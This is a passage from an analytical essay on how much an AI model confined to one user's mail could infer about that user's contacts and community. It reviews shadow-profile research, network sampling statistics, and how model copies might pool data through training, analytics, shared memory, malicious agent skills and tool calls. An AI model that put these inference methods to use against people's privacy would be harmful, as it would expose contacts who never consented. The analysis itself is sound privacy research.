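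Accuracy also varied widely between groups, which the averages do not show. Predictions for lesbian women did not measurably improve as the network grew. For gay men outside the network, accuracy depended on what share of their friends inside it were gay men. When the share was about a tenth, the method identified them only 9 percent of the time, though gay men made up 4 percent of the people with a stated interest. Accuracy was clearly higher when the share was between a fifth and a half. In a separate test on members who had kept their orientation private, accuracy rose 12 times as fast for gay men as for heterosexual men as other people disclosed more. The people whom exposure would harm most may therefore be unusually easy to identify through their friends.

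Garcia's second audit of Friendster, *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017), added relationship status. It found that the size of the network and people's willingness to share their contacts together improve predictions by more than the sum of their separate effects, because a larger network makes each shared contact list more revealing. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* notes that the study did not show that platforms build shadow profiles, and that Garcia deliberately used only basic, public information.

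Users' attributes can be predicted from their friends even when few people disclose their own. Horvát and colleagues cite *You are who you know*, a 2010 study by Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues, as an early demonstration that friends' attributes reveal a user's own. Mislove and colleagues could infer some attributes with high accuracy when only 20 percent of users had disclosed theirs. On Friendster, once about 30 percent of users had revealed their orientation, which users had done so made little difference to accuracy. A person who keeps quiet in these conditions gains very little privacy and does not protect anyone else's.

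The clearest success was in predicting where people live. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) began with 1,017 randomly chosen Twitter users and the 68,447 people they had mentioned at least four times. They could locate 630 of the original users. For each one, they kept only the contacts who had joined Twitter before the user and had posted from a phone app at least once, since the apps collected address books. They predicted that the user lived in the most common city among these contacts.

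Half of these predictions were within 69 kilometres of the person's true location, and 32 percent had the right city. When Garcia and colleagues used random Twitter users instead of the person's contacts, the median error was 6,309 kilometres, but that baseline is very easy to beat because Twitter users live all over the world. Methods with full information about a user are a more useful comparison, and they typically err by 28 to 57 kilometres. Predictions from friends alone came close to that, presumably because people mostly talk to others who live nearby.

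Garcia and colleagues had much less success predicting the short biographies on people's profiles. They converted each biography into numbers that reflect its meaning, then predicted a user's numbers by averaging those of their contacts. Over the whole sample, this was no better than using random people instead of contacts. It worked only for users with more contacts than average.

The supposed non-users in all these studies had joined the platform or would later join it. People who never join may have different friends, or friends who reveal less. Except for location, the predictions beat a sensible baseline only moderately or only for certain groups. Each prediction also drew on a database covering thousands or millions of people.

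### Where the 95 percent comes from

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) concluded in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* that after a person leaves a platform, the platform could still predict them with about 95 percent of the achievable accuracy by reading their friends' posts. This finding is much narrower than the common interpretation that friends reveal 95 percent of who someone is.

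Bagrow and colleagues chose 927 Twitter users and, for each, the 15 people that user mentioned most often. Together these people had written 30.9 million posts. The researchers asked how well anyone could predict the next word a user would write, given some earlier text. At each word in the user's posts, they looked for the longest run of words starting there that had already appeared in the earlier text. If there are many long matches, the user's writing is easy to predict.

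The average match length gives an estimate of the entropy h, the number of bits of uncertainty about each new word. An entropy of 6 bits is equivalent to choosing among 2⁶ = 64 equally likely words. A result called Fano's inequality then converts entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. For a user with a vocabulary of V words, the ceiling Π satisfies

h = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(V − 1),

where H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a guess with success rate Π is correct. No method, however clever, can predict the next word correctly more often than Π. The average user had a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, an entropy of about 6.6 bits and a ceiling of 53 percent when the earlier text consisted of the user's own posts.

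Bagrow and colleagues repeated the calculation with the contacts' posts, adding one contact at a time. They then extended the resulting curve beyond 15 contacts to estimate the result for an unlimited number.

| Earlier text | Ceiling on predicting the user's next word |
|---|---|
| The closest contact's posts | about 39% |
| The user's own posts | 53% |
| Posts by any number of strangers | 51.2% |
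| Posts by any number of contacts | 60.8% |
| Posts by any number of contacts and the user | 64.0% |

The 95 percent is 60.8 divided by 64.0. The same division gives strangers' posts 80 percent of the achievable accuracy, so these percentages don't measure how much of who someone is can be learned from other people's posts. The figure for strangers comes from two controls. In one, the researchers swapped contacts at random between users. In the other, they replaced each contact's posts with random English posts from the same hours, which preserved whatever was in the news. Both gave an accuracy of 51.2 percent, because much of what anyone writes consists of common phrases and remarks about current events.

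A fairer calculation takes the 51.2% ceiling for strangers as its baseline. Contacts raise that ceiling by 9.6 percentage points, to 60.8%, and contacts and the user together raise it by 12.8 points, to 64.0%. Friends therefore supply about three quarters of the gain that is specific to the person or their circle. Even so, eight or nine contacts were enough to match the user's own earlier posts.

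However, all these percentages are upper limits on accuracy. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that predictability means the highest accuracy any method could reach, and that existing methods may fall well short of it. Bagrow and colleagues did not build a system that predicted people's words, and they did not infer anyone's age, politics or health. Many of the easiest words to predict, such as "the" and "of", reveal little about the writer, while a sensitive fact may depend on a single rare word.

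The study does suggest how predicting words might lead to a profile. Someone could train a language model on the available text and check what probability it assigns to various statements about a political party. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Better evidence that friends' writing reveals traits comes from a 2017 study by Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky. According to Garcia and colleagues, they inferred attributes of Twitter users using only text written by the users' contacts.

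Bagrow and colleagues also extend their conclusion to people who have never used a platform. This is harder to accept because the contacts in the study were often talking to the user, and those who mentioned the user more often were better predictors. If the user had never joined, those conversations would not have happened there, and the contacts' posts would have contained less about the user. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem for people who leave, since their friends' later behaviour may change and information goes out of date.

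### One informant and many targets

A more basic obstacle to applying any of this research to a confined assistant is that the platforms in these studies used data from many people to predict one. If Maria stays off Friendster, dozens of her friends may still be on it, and each provides a separate clue about her. A confined assistant instead has to use data from one user, Tom, to predict his 150 contacts.

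In the campaign example, suppose a platform knows ten of Maria's friends and whether each is active. If the friends' activity is independent given Maria's own, each active friend multiplies the odds that she is active by 0.37/0.07 = 5.3, and each inactive friend multiplies them by 0.63/0.93 = 0.68. The starting odds are 1 to 9. If four of the ten are active, the probability that Maria is active is 89 percent; if only one is, it is 2 percent. Tom's activity alone would put the estimate at 37 percent if he is active and 7 percent if he isn't. Real friends influence each other and share surroundings, so ten of them give less information than ten independent clues would, but still far more than one friend does.

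Bagrow and colleagues' results for single contacts show the same weakness. The closest contact's posts gave a ceiling of about 39 percent, compared with 53 percent from the user's own posts, and part of that 39 percent must come from ordinary English and shared news. The closest contact's ceiling also ranged from almost zero for some users to near 60 percent for others. Adding the closest contact's posts to the user's own raised the ceiling by only 1.9 percentage points, and adding those of all 15 contacts raised it by 6.9. For comparison, removing the user's posts from the previous four hours lowered it by 1.4 points.

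Those figures are for predicting the user from a contact, whereas the assistant has to predict contacts from the user. The study's supplement reports the reverse test. As in the original direction, the less often two people were in contact, the less one's posts revealed about the other's. The user's posts revealed more about contacts the user mentioned often. But a contact whose posts predicted the user well was, if anything, slightly harder to predict from the user's posts. Tom rarely writes to most of his 150 contacts, and his own writing would be a very poor guide to those people.

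A contact list can name many people but contain little about each one. *Using Partially-Observed Facebook Networks to Develop a Peer-Based HIV Prevention Intervention* collected the Facebook friend lists of 298 participants in a health study. The lists named 182,998 non-participants, about 600 per participant. They showed whether each participant was friends with each non-participant, about 54 million pairs in all, but not which of the nearly 17 billion possible pairs of non-participants were friends. A single participant's list would have shown only that several hundred people had one acquaintance in common.

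The method that Horvát and colleagues used would have the same difficulty with Tom's address book. It counts how many members know both of two non-members and looks at the ties among those members. Tom is the only member the assistant can see, so the count is one for every pair of his contacts. It cannot distinguish Ahmed and Joan, who are friends, from Ahmed and Tom's dentist, who have never met.

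But Tom's assistant can also read the messages that other people sent him, which partly restore the advantage that the platforms had. Maria's own messages are the best source of information about her, but messages from her friends are also evidence, even when they don't mention her. In the ego network described earlier, the assistant has material from 31 of the 150 people Maria knows, including Tom. That is about a fifth, roughly the fraction of users whose disclosures were enough for Mislove and colleagues' predictions. Group threads and recipient lists can also show which of Tom's contacts know each other, so the assistant is no longer limited to a count of one.

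The comparison favors the assistant, because both studies had better data than Tom's mailbox provides. Mislove and colleagues could see the friendship network itself, whereas the mailbox contains only traces of it. Bagrow and colleagues used the 15 people each user mentioned most and had up to 3,200 public posts from each. The 31 people in Tom's mailbox may not include anyone Maria is close to, and some may have written to him only twice in ten years, about something minor.

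The advantage is therefore greatest in groups whose members all know one another and all write to the user, such as a family, a small workplace or the residents of Mill Street. For each member, the assistant may be able to draw on a dozen other people as well as the person's own words. For a plumber or an old school friend who knows nobody else in Tom's life, it has only Tom and whatever that person has sent him.

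Messages that Tom receives also help the assistant make estimates about people he has never met. If the assistant knows only that Tom is active in the campaign, it estimates an 18 percent chance that a friend of Ahmed's is active. Once it has read a message in which Ahmed says that he is active too, it can reason from Ahmed instead of Tom, and the estimate rises to 37 percent. The assistant could in principle make such estimates for thousands of strangers, though it will seldom know who they are.

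## From one person's circle to the whole population

Suppose 90 of Tom's 150 contacts oppose the data centre. His assistant might infer that about 60 percent of the town opposes it. If the contacts were a random sample, this would be as good as a small opinion poll, and premise 3 would be false for the population as well as for the people around the user. But all 150 know Tom, and people who know the same person tend to resemble each other, so the sample is much less informative about the town than a random sample of the same size.

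### How many people a circle is worth

Write 1 for a contact who holds some opinion and 0 for one who doesn't, and let p be the share of the population that holds it. One contact's answer has variance p(1 − p), and the average of k independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/k. Now let r be the correlation between two contacts of the same person. Adding the covariances of all the pairs gives the average a variance of

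p(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

A random sample would have the same variance if it contained

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

people. This number is the effective sample size. However large k becomes, it stays below 1/r, because circles differ from one another. One resident may know dozens of campaigners and another none. More contacts from Tom's circle describe that circle more exactly, but they don't show how unusual it is.

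In the campaign example, the correlation of 0.3 between friends implies a correlation of 0.09 between two contacts who resemble each other only through Tom. His 150 contacts therefore provide as much information as 150/14.41, or about 10, independent people, and adding more contacts could never raise that number above about 11. The table gives the 95 percent margin of error for an opinion that half the population holds.

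| Contacts | Worth in independent people | Margin of error | Margin for a random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | ±42 points | ±31 points |
| 50 | 9.2 | ±32 points | ±14 points |
| 150 | 10.4 | ±30 points | ±8 points |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | ±30 points | ±3 points |

If 60 percent of Tom's contacts oppose the data centre, the share in the town could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent.

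Even this estimate is optimistic, because many of the contacts know each other. In the ego network described earlier, each contact was friends with 30 of the others. If pairs of friends have a correlation of 0.3 and other pairs 0.09, the average correlation rises to 0.13. The circle then provides about as much information as a random sample of seven people, and the margin of error is 36 points.

An assistant could try to correct for Tom's own slant, since it knows which side he is on. If Tom opposes the data centre and the correlation between friends is 0.3, the expected share of opponents among his friends is p + 0.3(1 − p), where p is the share in the town. An observed share of 65 percent therefore implies that p is 50 percent. If Tom's contacts resembled each other only through him, this correction would remove the ceiling of 11, and 150 contacts would be worth about 80 people. But friendships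 among the contacts reduce the worth of the corrected estimate to about 10 people. The assistant also has to know the correlation. Language models tend to exaggerate it in politics, and an assistant that took it to be 0.6 would estimate from the same 65 percent that 12.5 percent of the town is opposed.

The figure of 0.09 is only an illustration, and real correlations depend heavily on the trait. *How Many People Do You Know in Prison?* (Zheng, Salganik and Gelman, 2006) analysed telephone surveys in which 1,370 American adults said how many people they knew in each of 32 groups. The median respondent knew about 610 people. For each group, the researchers divided the variance of the answers by the variance expected if people formed acquaintances at random. The ratio was 1 to 2 for people with a given first name, 2 to 3 for diabetics, and about 10 for homeless people, who are concentrated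 geographically and socially.

For rare groups, this ratio is roughly the factor 1 + (k − 1)r in the formula above, so dividing the size of a circle by it gives the effective sample size. For a circle of 610 people, that is at least 300 for estimating how common a first name is, 200 to 300 for diabetes, and about 60 for homelessness. These are all much better than 10, but a rare group also requires a much larger sample. Respondents knew one person in prison on average, but almost 3 percent knew at least ten and 70 percent knew nobody there, so an assistant that estimated the prison population from one user's acquaintances would usually arrive at zero.

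### Errors that more contacts do not reduce

The effective sample size accounts only for chance differences between circles. It assumes that circles are right on average, and often they aren't.

One cause is the friendship paradox, in which people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Suppose half the town's residents have 50 friends each, the other half have 250, and friendships are otherwise random. The sociable half appear in five times as many address books, so they make up 83 percent of all contacts. The average resident has 150 friends, but the average contact has 217. Suppose also that 60 percent of the sociable residents and 20 percent of the others oppose the data centre. Opponents then make up 40 percent of residents but 53 percent of the average address book. Collecting more contacts in the same way would only make the assistant more confident in the false conclusion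 that most residents are opposed. Mail distorts the sample in a similar way, because the people who write most supply most of the text.

In *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015), Lerman, Yan and Wu trace the majority illusion to the friendship paradox. Under this illusion, a behaviour looks far more common among people's friends than it is in the population. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) illustrates it with a karate club of 34 members. If eight particular members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would see it in at least half of their friends. The illusion is stronger when popular people hold the belief and when they are mostly connected to less popular people.

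In the most extreme cases, the majority illusion misleads everyone. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) shows a network in which the minority opinion prevails among every member's friends. *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) proves that a weak form of the illusion can occur in any network. These results concern opinions placed so as to mislead, so they don't tell us how often the illusion occurs in real towns. But they do show that an assistant can't rule it out by counting contacts. It would have to know who is popular, and Tom's files contain little information about how many friends Ahmed has.

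Homophily biases estimates in a direction that depends on the user. Judging only by their friends, an active resident in the campaign example would overestimate the campaign's size by a factor of 3.7, and an inactive one would underestimate it by about a third.

*Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (Lee, Karimi and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 101 Americans, 99 Germans and 100 South Koreans. Participants said whether they had traits such as smoking, how common each trait was among the adults they met face to face, and how common they thought it was in their country. The researchers compared the last answer with national statistics. Where people mostly knew others like themselves, those in the minority tended to overestimate the minority's size, and those in the majority tended to underestimate it. The errors were larger for smaller minorities.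 The researchers also calculated what each group would perceive in six real networks if people judged only by their direct contacts, and found the same pattern.

They then used simulated networks to test whether people could improve their estimates by averaging in their contacts' perceptions. This helped when most ties were between the groups, but made little difference when people were mainly connected to others like themselves. Tom's assistant would therefore gain little from reading what his friends believe "everyone round here" thinks. The survey was small, and its participants could have learned about their country from the news. A language model has learned far more from such sources than any participant had, so these biases affect only the part of its estimate that comes from the user's circle.

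### Surveys that ask about friends

Although a single person's circle is unreliable, surveys that ask people about their friends can be very accurate. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, added two questions to polls before the American presidential election of 2016 and the French one of 2017. They asked participants what percentage of their social contacts were likely to vote, and what percentage of those would vote for each candidate. The two American polls, by the research company GfK and the University of Southern California (USC), had 1,822 and 2,229 participants, and the French poll had 1,003. The researchers compared forecasts based on these answers with forecasts based on the participants' own voting intentions.

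| Election and poll | Average error in candidates' vote shares, own intentions | Average error, social circles |
|---|---|---|
| United States, GfK | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
| United States, USC | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| France, first round | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| France, second round | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |

The circle question also predicted turnout better, especially in France, where 75.8 percent voted in the first round. Participants' own intentions implied a turnout of 89.6 percent, while their reports about their circles implied 74.7 percent. In the USC poll, which had only about 44 participants per state, answers to the circle question indicated the right winner in 77 percent of states, compared with 61 percent for own intentions. However, the circle question gave a larger error in the gap between Clinton and Trump, at 4.4 points instead of 0.9 in one poll and 6.0 instead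 of 3.6 in the other.

Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues found the same advantage in later elections in the Netherlands and Sweden (*Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, 2022). In the 2020 American election, Galesic (2020) reported that the circle question largely outperformed the usual one, although its results wrongly suggested that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College.

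Galesic and colleagues give several possible reasons for the improvement. Asking about friends brings in people who never answer polls, and participants may admit that their friends support an embarrassing candidate but not that they do themselves. Friends may also change how a participant eventually votes. These reasons do not make one circle a good sample. The participants came from many circles, so one person's left-leaning friends could offset another's right-leaning ones. Galesic and colleagues warn that if the participants are unrepresentative, the average of their reports will probably be wrong too.

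In the GfK poll, the standard error for Clinton's share was 1.22 points from participants' own intentions and 0.78 points from their reports about their social circles. The squared ratio is 2.4, so one report about a whole circle carried about as much statistical information as 2.4 people's own answers, far below the 10 in the campaign example. In the USC poll, participants said that roughly 70 percent of their contacts who would vote agreed with them, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between friends when the two sides are equal. If contacts resembled each other only because each resembled the participant, a circle would carry as much information as up to six people's answers. Ties among contacts probably explain part of the gap between 2.4 and six, and some participants may have overestimated how much their friends agreed with them. An assistant that read the friends' own messages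 would avoid some of that error.

The network scale-up method uses the same kind of knowledge to estimate the size of groups that ordinary surveys can't reach. Laga, Bao and Niu (2020), in *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method*, trace it to the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, after which a researcher asked people around the city how many of the dead they had known. If respondent i knows dᵢ people in total, of whom yᵢ belong to the hidden group, and N is the size of the population, the usual estimate of the group's size is

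N × (sum of all yᵢ) / (sum of all dᵢ).

Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers estimate this from groups of known size. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone who knows two of the 358,000 Nicoles among 280 million Americans, which suggests that this person knows about 1,560 people in total. Averaging over many names and groups makes the figure more reliable. The respondents in their data knew 0.63 homeless people on average, so if they each knew 750 people, the estimated number of homeless people in the country is 0.63/750 × 280 million, or about 240,000.

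In *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, Feehan and Salganik (2014) explain that the method uses what ordinary people know about hidden populations through their personal networks. But researchers have to collect, combine and adjust that information, and the adjustments can be large. Laga and colleagues cite a study in which people with HIV said that only 49 percent of their relatives knew they had it. If other acquaintances were no better informed, the unadjusted estimate would be about half the true number. Respondents also forget people when they have only half a minute to think.

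A mailbox would help with forgetting, since an assistant can search ten years of messages. It wouldn't help with secrets that Maria has kept from Tom, and it would worsen a third problem, which is that some people are much more likely than others to know members of a group because of where they live or what they do. Laga and colleagues mention a study that estimated an unusually high rate of HIV because all its respondents lived in Florida. Interviewing a representative sample of people reduces this error, but an assistant confined to Tom's data has a sample of one.

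### What a small window can reveal in theory

A small part of a system can sometimes reveal much about the whole, as a theorem by Benjamini and Lovasz in *Global Information from Local Observation* shows. Their example is a network drawn on a closed surface, such as a sphere or a doughnut. The observer sees only a small connected part of the network and wants to find the surface's genus, which is the number of holes it has (zero for a sphere, one for a doughnut).

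Every link in the network carries a number. At each step, a random process adjusts the numbers around one node so that the flow in equals the flow out, then makes a similar adjustment around one face, a region that the links enclose. Occasionally it also adds 1 to a random link. Between these disturbances, the numbers settle towards patterns balanced at every node and face. A surface with g holes has 2g independent patterns of this kind. Benjamini and Lovasz prove that a balanced pattern that is zero throughout a suitable window is zero everywhere, so different patterns always look different to the observer. The observer counts the independent patterns that appear in the window over time and halves the result to get the number of holes. The method succeeds with a probability of at least 80 percent, and repeating it makes success as likely as the observer wants.

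The assumptions are very strong. The observer has to know the rules of the process, how often disturbances occur, and upper limits on the size of the network and the number of holes. Disturbances must be rare, the observation must be long, and the window must have many connections to the rest of the network. The result is only one number about the network's overall shape, which doesn't show what is happening at any particular place outside the window.

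Benjamini and Lovasz also consider a different process, in which a walker moves at random through a network and an observer records only the times of its visits to one place. Even an infinite record is not always enough to identify the network. *Waiting for a bat to fly by (in polynomial time)* compares this observer to someone in a dark cave who hears a bat pass now and then. If the network looks the same from every node, the times between visits reveal roughly how quickly the walker spreads through it. In some less regular networks, they don't reveal this.

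Tom's mailbox contains traces of distant events. A supplier raises prices, a cousin loses a job, and three friends complain about the same new tax. But nobody knows the rules of society as exactly as the theorem requires, and those rules change. Still, the theorem shows that a small window is not enough to prove premise 3. How much an observer can infer from the window depends on what the observer already knows about the process outside it, and pretraining gives a model quite a lot of that knowledge.

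### Adding the circle to what the model already knows

Suppose the model's prior for the share of opponents in the town is 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and Tom's circle suggests 60 percent, with a standard error of 15.5 points. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each source by one over its squared error:

weight of the circle = (1/15.5²) / (1/10² + 1/15.5²) = 0.29,

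combined error = 1 / √(1/10² + 1/15.5²) = 8.4 points.

The combined estimate is 0.71 × 45 + 0.29 × 60 = 49 percent. Reading all of Tom's contacts reduces the model's uncertainty from 10 points to 8.4. In the notation used earlier, I(S;D | T) is about a quarter of a bit for this one share.

The same calculation is simpler in numbers of people. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a model's worth as the size of the random sample that would match its average squared error. They prove that a model worth r respondents and n independent real ones, properly weighted, are together worth n + r. On an evenly divided question, a model with a standard deviation of 10 points is worth 25 respondents. Adding Tom's circle brings the total to about 35, which again gives an error of 8.4 points.

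A prior worth 25 people is realistic. Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, and found them worth between 7 and 49 respondents. According to Bang and colleagues, an earlier, stricter measure from Huang, Wu and Wang's *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) would give roughly half as many on older surveys. Tom's circle would get 60 percent of the weight beside a prior worth 7 people, and less than 20 percent beside one worth 49. For a presidential election, where one circle was worth 2.4 people, it would get about 9 percent beside a prior worth 25.

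These gains depend on the assistant accounting for how weak its sample is. If it treated Tom's 150 contacts as 150 independent people, it would give them 86 percent of the weight, and the combined error would be 13.4 points, worse than if it had ignored them. The two sources are also probably not independent. People who write a lot online are overrepresented in training text, and if Tom's friends also write a lot online, the prior and the circle will tend to be wrong in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the best combination has an error of 9.9 points, so the circle adds almost nothing.

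### What the prior lacks

The circle matters more when there is good reason to doubt the model's prior. Suppose the operator of the data centre admitted last week, long after the model's training ended, that it had polluted the river. A prior with a standard deviation of 25 points might then be more reasonable than one with 10. Tom's circle would get 72 percent of the weight, and the combined error would be 13.2 points. This is less accurate than the estimate before the scandal, but much more accurate than the prior alone.

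An assistant may also judge changes in public opinion better than the level of opinion at any one time. If Tom's circle has always been more hostile to the data centre than the town has, that difference cancels out when the assistant compares this month's messages with last month's. The method fails if his friends react to the news differently from other residents, which is quite possible. Galesic and colleagues found some evidence that people's reports about their contacts can show a change early. In the USC panel, these reports had turned towards Trump by September 2016, while participants' own stated intentions still favoured Clinton. But that result averaged the answers of 1,263 people, and data from one circle would be much noisier.

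A model may also lack information about local conditions. It can estimate a town's opinions from its mix of ages, occupations and past votes, but its training data may not mention that the local hospital is closing or that half the street works for the same firm. Communities that write little online are likely to gain most. Even the best model that Bang and colleagues tested was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents on Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and a global collection of survey questions.

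Tom's files can also contain statistics that others have compiled. The residents' association may send him the results of its survey, or a newspaper's daily email may report a regional poll. A rule against web search doesn't block these, because they arrive as ordinary mail. Bang and colleagues found that, for 44 questions an American weekly poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone was as informative as 286 respondents to the later poll. On that evidence, the assistant could learn far more about the town from one recent attachment than from 150 contacts.

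A total can also help the assistant estimate opinion within groups. Bang and colleagues had the strongest model predict how twenty demographic and political groups answered a poll. When they gave it the poll's overall result, its predictions became as informative as polling 163 people per group, up from 27. The model's errors for a group and for the whole population were similar, so knowing the true total let it correct both. These were national polls, and no one has run the same test on a town. If the method works there too, an assistant with the association's total could make a fairly good guess at how pensioners and tenants differ, which would help anyone who wants to target them.

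In very small communities, the assistant may be able to count opinions instead of estimating them. Suppose 80 adults live on Mill Street, and Tom's files show the views of 60 of them, 45 of whom oppose the data centre. Whatever the other 20 think, between 56 and 81 percent of the street is opposed. That range could be wrong only if people didn't tell Tom the truth or have since changed their minds.

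## Whether separate copies stay separate

Tom's assistant can count opinions on Mill Street but has little information about the next street, where another user's assistant may be able to count opinions too. If these two assistants and thousands of others combined their counts, the small size of each user's circle would no longer matter much. Premise 4 of the argument for confinement is that separate copies do not pool what they learn.

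### What a thousand circles add up to

Tom's 150 contacts are worth only about 10 independent people, because they all know Tom. The contacts of a stranger at the other end of the country have their own slant, which has nothing to do with his. The average of m unrelated circles therefore has 1/m of the variance of one circle, and their effective sample sizes simply add up. With the same correlations as before, and an opinion that half the population holds, the results are:

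| Users whose circles are pooled | Contacts | Worth in independent people | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 10 | ±30 points |
| 10 | 1,500 | 104 | ±10 points |
| 100 | 15,000 | 1,040 | ±3 points |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 10,400 | ±1 point |

Data from a thousand circles also makes the model's own prior almost irrelevant. A prior that counts as much as data on 25 people gets 71 percent of the weight when combined with Tom's circle alone, but only 0.25 percent when combined with a thousand circles.

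However, the margin of error covers only random error, and pooling does not shrink a bias that all the circles share. In the earlier friendship paradox example, opponents of the data centre made up 40 percent of the town but 53 percent of the average address book, because sociable people appear in more of them. A thousand such address books would still give 53 percent, plus or minus one point. People who use AI assistants also differ from people who don't. If that difference moved the result by three points, the 150,000 contacts would be about as accurate as a random sample of 270 people.

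Pooling can correct some biases when the circles overlap. Suppose 1,000 of the town's 20,000 residents, chosen at random, use the assistant, and the copies can recognise when two address books list the same person. A resident with 250 friends appears in 12 or 13 of the books, and one with 50 friends appears in two or three, but the copies can count each person once. About 96 percent of residents appear in at least one book. If the copies know these residents' opinions, they will find that 41 percent are opposed, which is almost exactly right.

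### Later models trained on conversations

Today's copies can't change the weights they share, but their provider can train the next model on their conversations. Those conversations can then influence every later copy, usually after some months. Such training breaks the condition that a user's data never trains other people's assistants.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed the privacy policies of six leading American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Some keep the chats indefinitely, and four appear to train on children's chats.

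OpenAI writes in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, this training is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, but off by default for business accounts and developers who use the models through its API. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if the user gives an answer in it a thumbs up or down.

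In 2024, Anthropic did not train its models on users' conversations by default. With *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* in 2025, it began asking consumer users for permission to do so, and it keeps the chats of those who agree for five years instead of 30 days. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that the setting is on by default for new users. Switching it off later does not remove anything from models that Anthropic has already trained. In *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic states that it does not use raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, which is important for an assistant that reads mail or files. It may still use text that someone copies into the conversation.

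With Google, reading mail and training are harder to separate. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google uses chats to train its models while a setting called Keep Activity is on. In March 2025 the corresponding setting was on by default for adults. Turning Keep Activity off also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, so it can no longer look things up in the user's email.

OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data. These steps protect personal details much better than they hide general patterns. If 200,000 people mention that they rent their homes and worry about electricity prices, a filter can delete every name and address and still leave the association between renting and worrying intact. Conversations may add the most about people who never post in public, since pretraining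 data covers them least. Ratings could also teach a model which answers please people and which annoy them. Outsiders can't easily judge how much all this adds to a model already trained on a large part of the internet.

### Usage statistics

A provider can also study its users without training on their chats. Doing so breaks the condition that the provider learns nothing about how people use the assistant, not even anonymous totals.

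*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing so. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software converts the summaries into embeddings, groups similar ones, and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each group, and another check removes groups that still contain private information. To test the system, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats with a known mix of topics. The system put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

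Anthropic used Clio to analyze a million real conversations and found that more than a tenth were about building websites and mobile apps. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care for the elderly. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues write that such coordinated misuse can be invisible in any individual conversation. A copy of Claude confined to one of those accounts would have seen only an ordinary request for marketing text.

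Clio treats information as private if it could identify a person or a very small group, such as a village of 100 people. By that rule, it should hide Mill Street, with its 80 adults, but not the town. Apple makes a similar distinction when it analyzes the prompts people use to create custom emoji. It sets the noise so that hundreds of people have to use a term before Apple can discover it.

OpenAI publishes statistics of this kind for whole countries. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a growing share of ChatGPT messages nearly everywhere, and that their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. Those figures cover only users who had stated their age. An earlier OpenAI study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classified users by first name and found that the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January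 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025.

Such statistics describe what a company's users do with a chatbot, not what a population thinks about taxes or data centres, mostly because of the questions analysts choose to ask. Clio groups conversations by the answers to a question about each one, such as what task the user wants done. An analyst could ask about political worries instead, but the results would still leave out everyone who doesn't use the product or doesn't discuss politics with it.

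The provider's staff see these statistics first, and the copies get them only if somebody passes them on. Apple can turn its findings about email into training data. OpenAI offers its country figures for download, so any assistant with web access can read them.

### Caches, memories and installed skills

Shared caches and memory stores break the conditions of isolated context and isolated memory, usually by accident. Besides the two sessions that shared a cache, Chen and colleagues describe organisations where several departments share a fine-tuned model or document-search system, which can give one department access to another's information. In some systems with many users, agents working on separate tasks read from a common memory.

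An agent on the user's own computer avoids the provider's servers but has its own security weaknesses. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, and several of their protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. People extend these agents with skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code from online marketplaces. In February 2026 the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. If thousands of people installed the same one, its author could collect data from all of them.

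Leaks like these mostly expose individual facts. A faulty cache might show Tom a stranger's medical question, but his assistant would need thousands of such errors to estimate how common the illness is. A memory that every copy can read and write is much more serious, because it is the growing database that markov described, and the table of pooled circles would then apply directly.

### Tools and other people's assistants

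Web search and other tools break the condition of no contact with outside sources, and information flows in both directions. In *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (2026), Shabista, Gupta and Raunak give the example of an agent that runs entirely on a home computer. If its user asks about the weather at the doctor's office, the agent sends the exact coordinates to a weather service. In their preliminary tests of a prototype smart-home agent, most tool calls contained identifying or sensitive details. If a million local agents use the same weather service, its operator can pool the data from their requests, even though the agents can't share data with each other.

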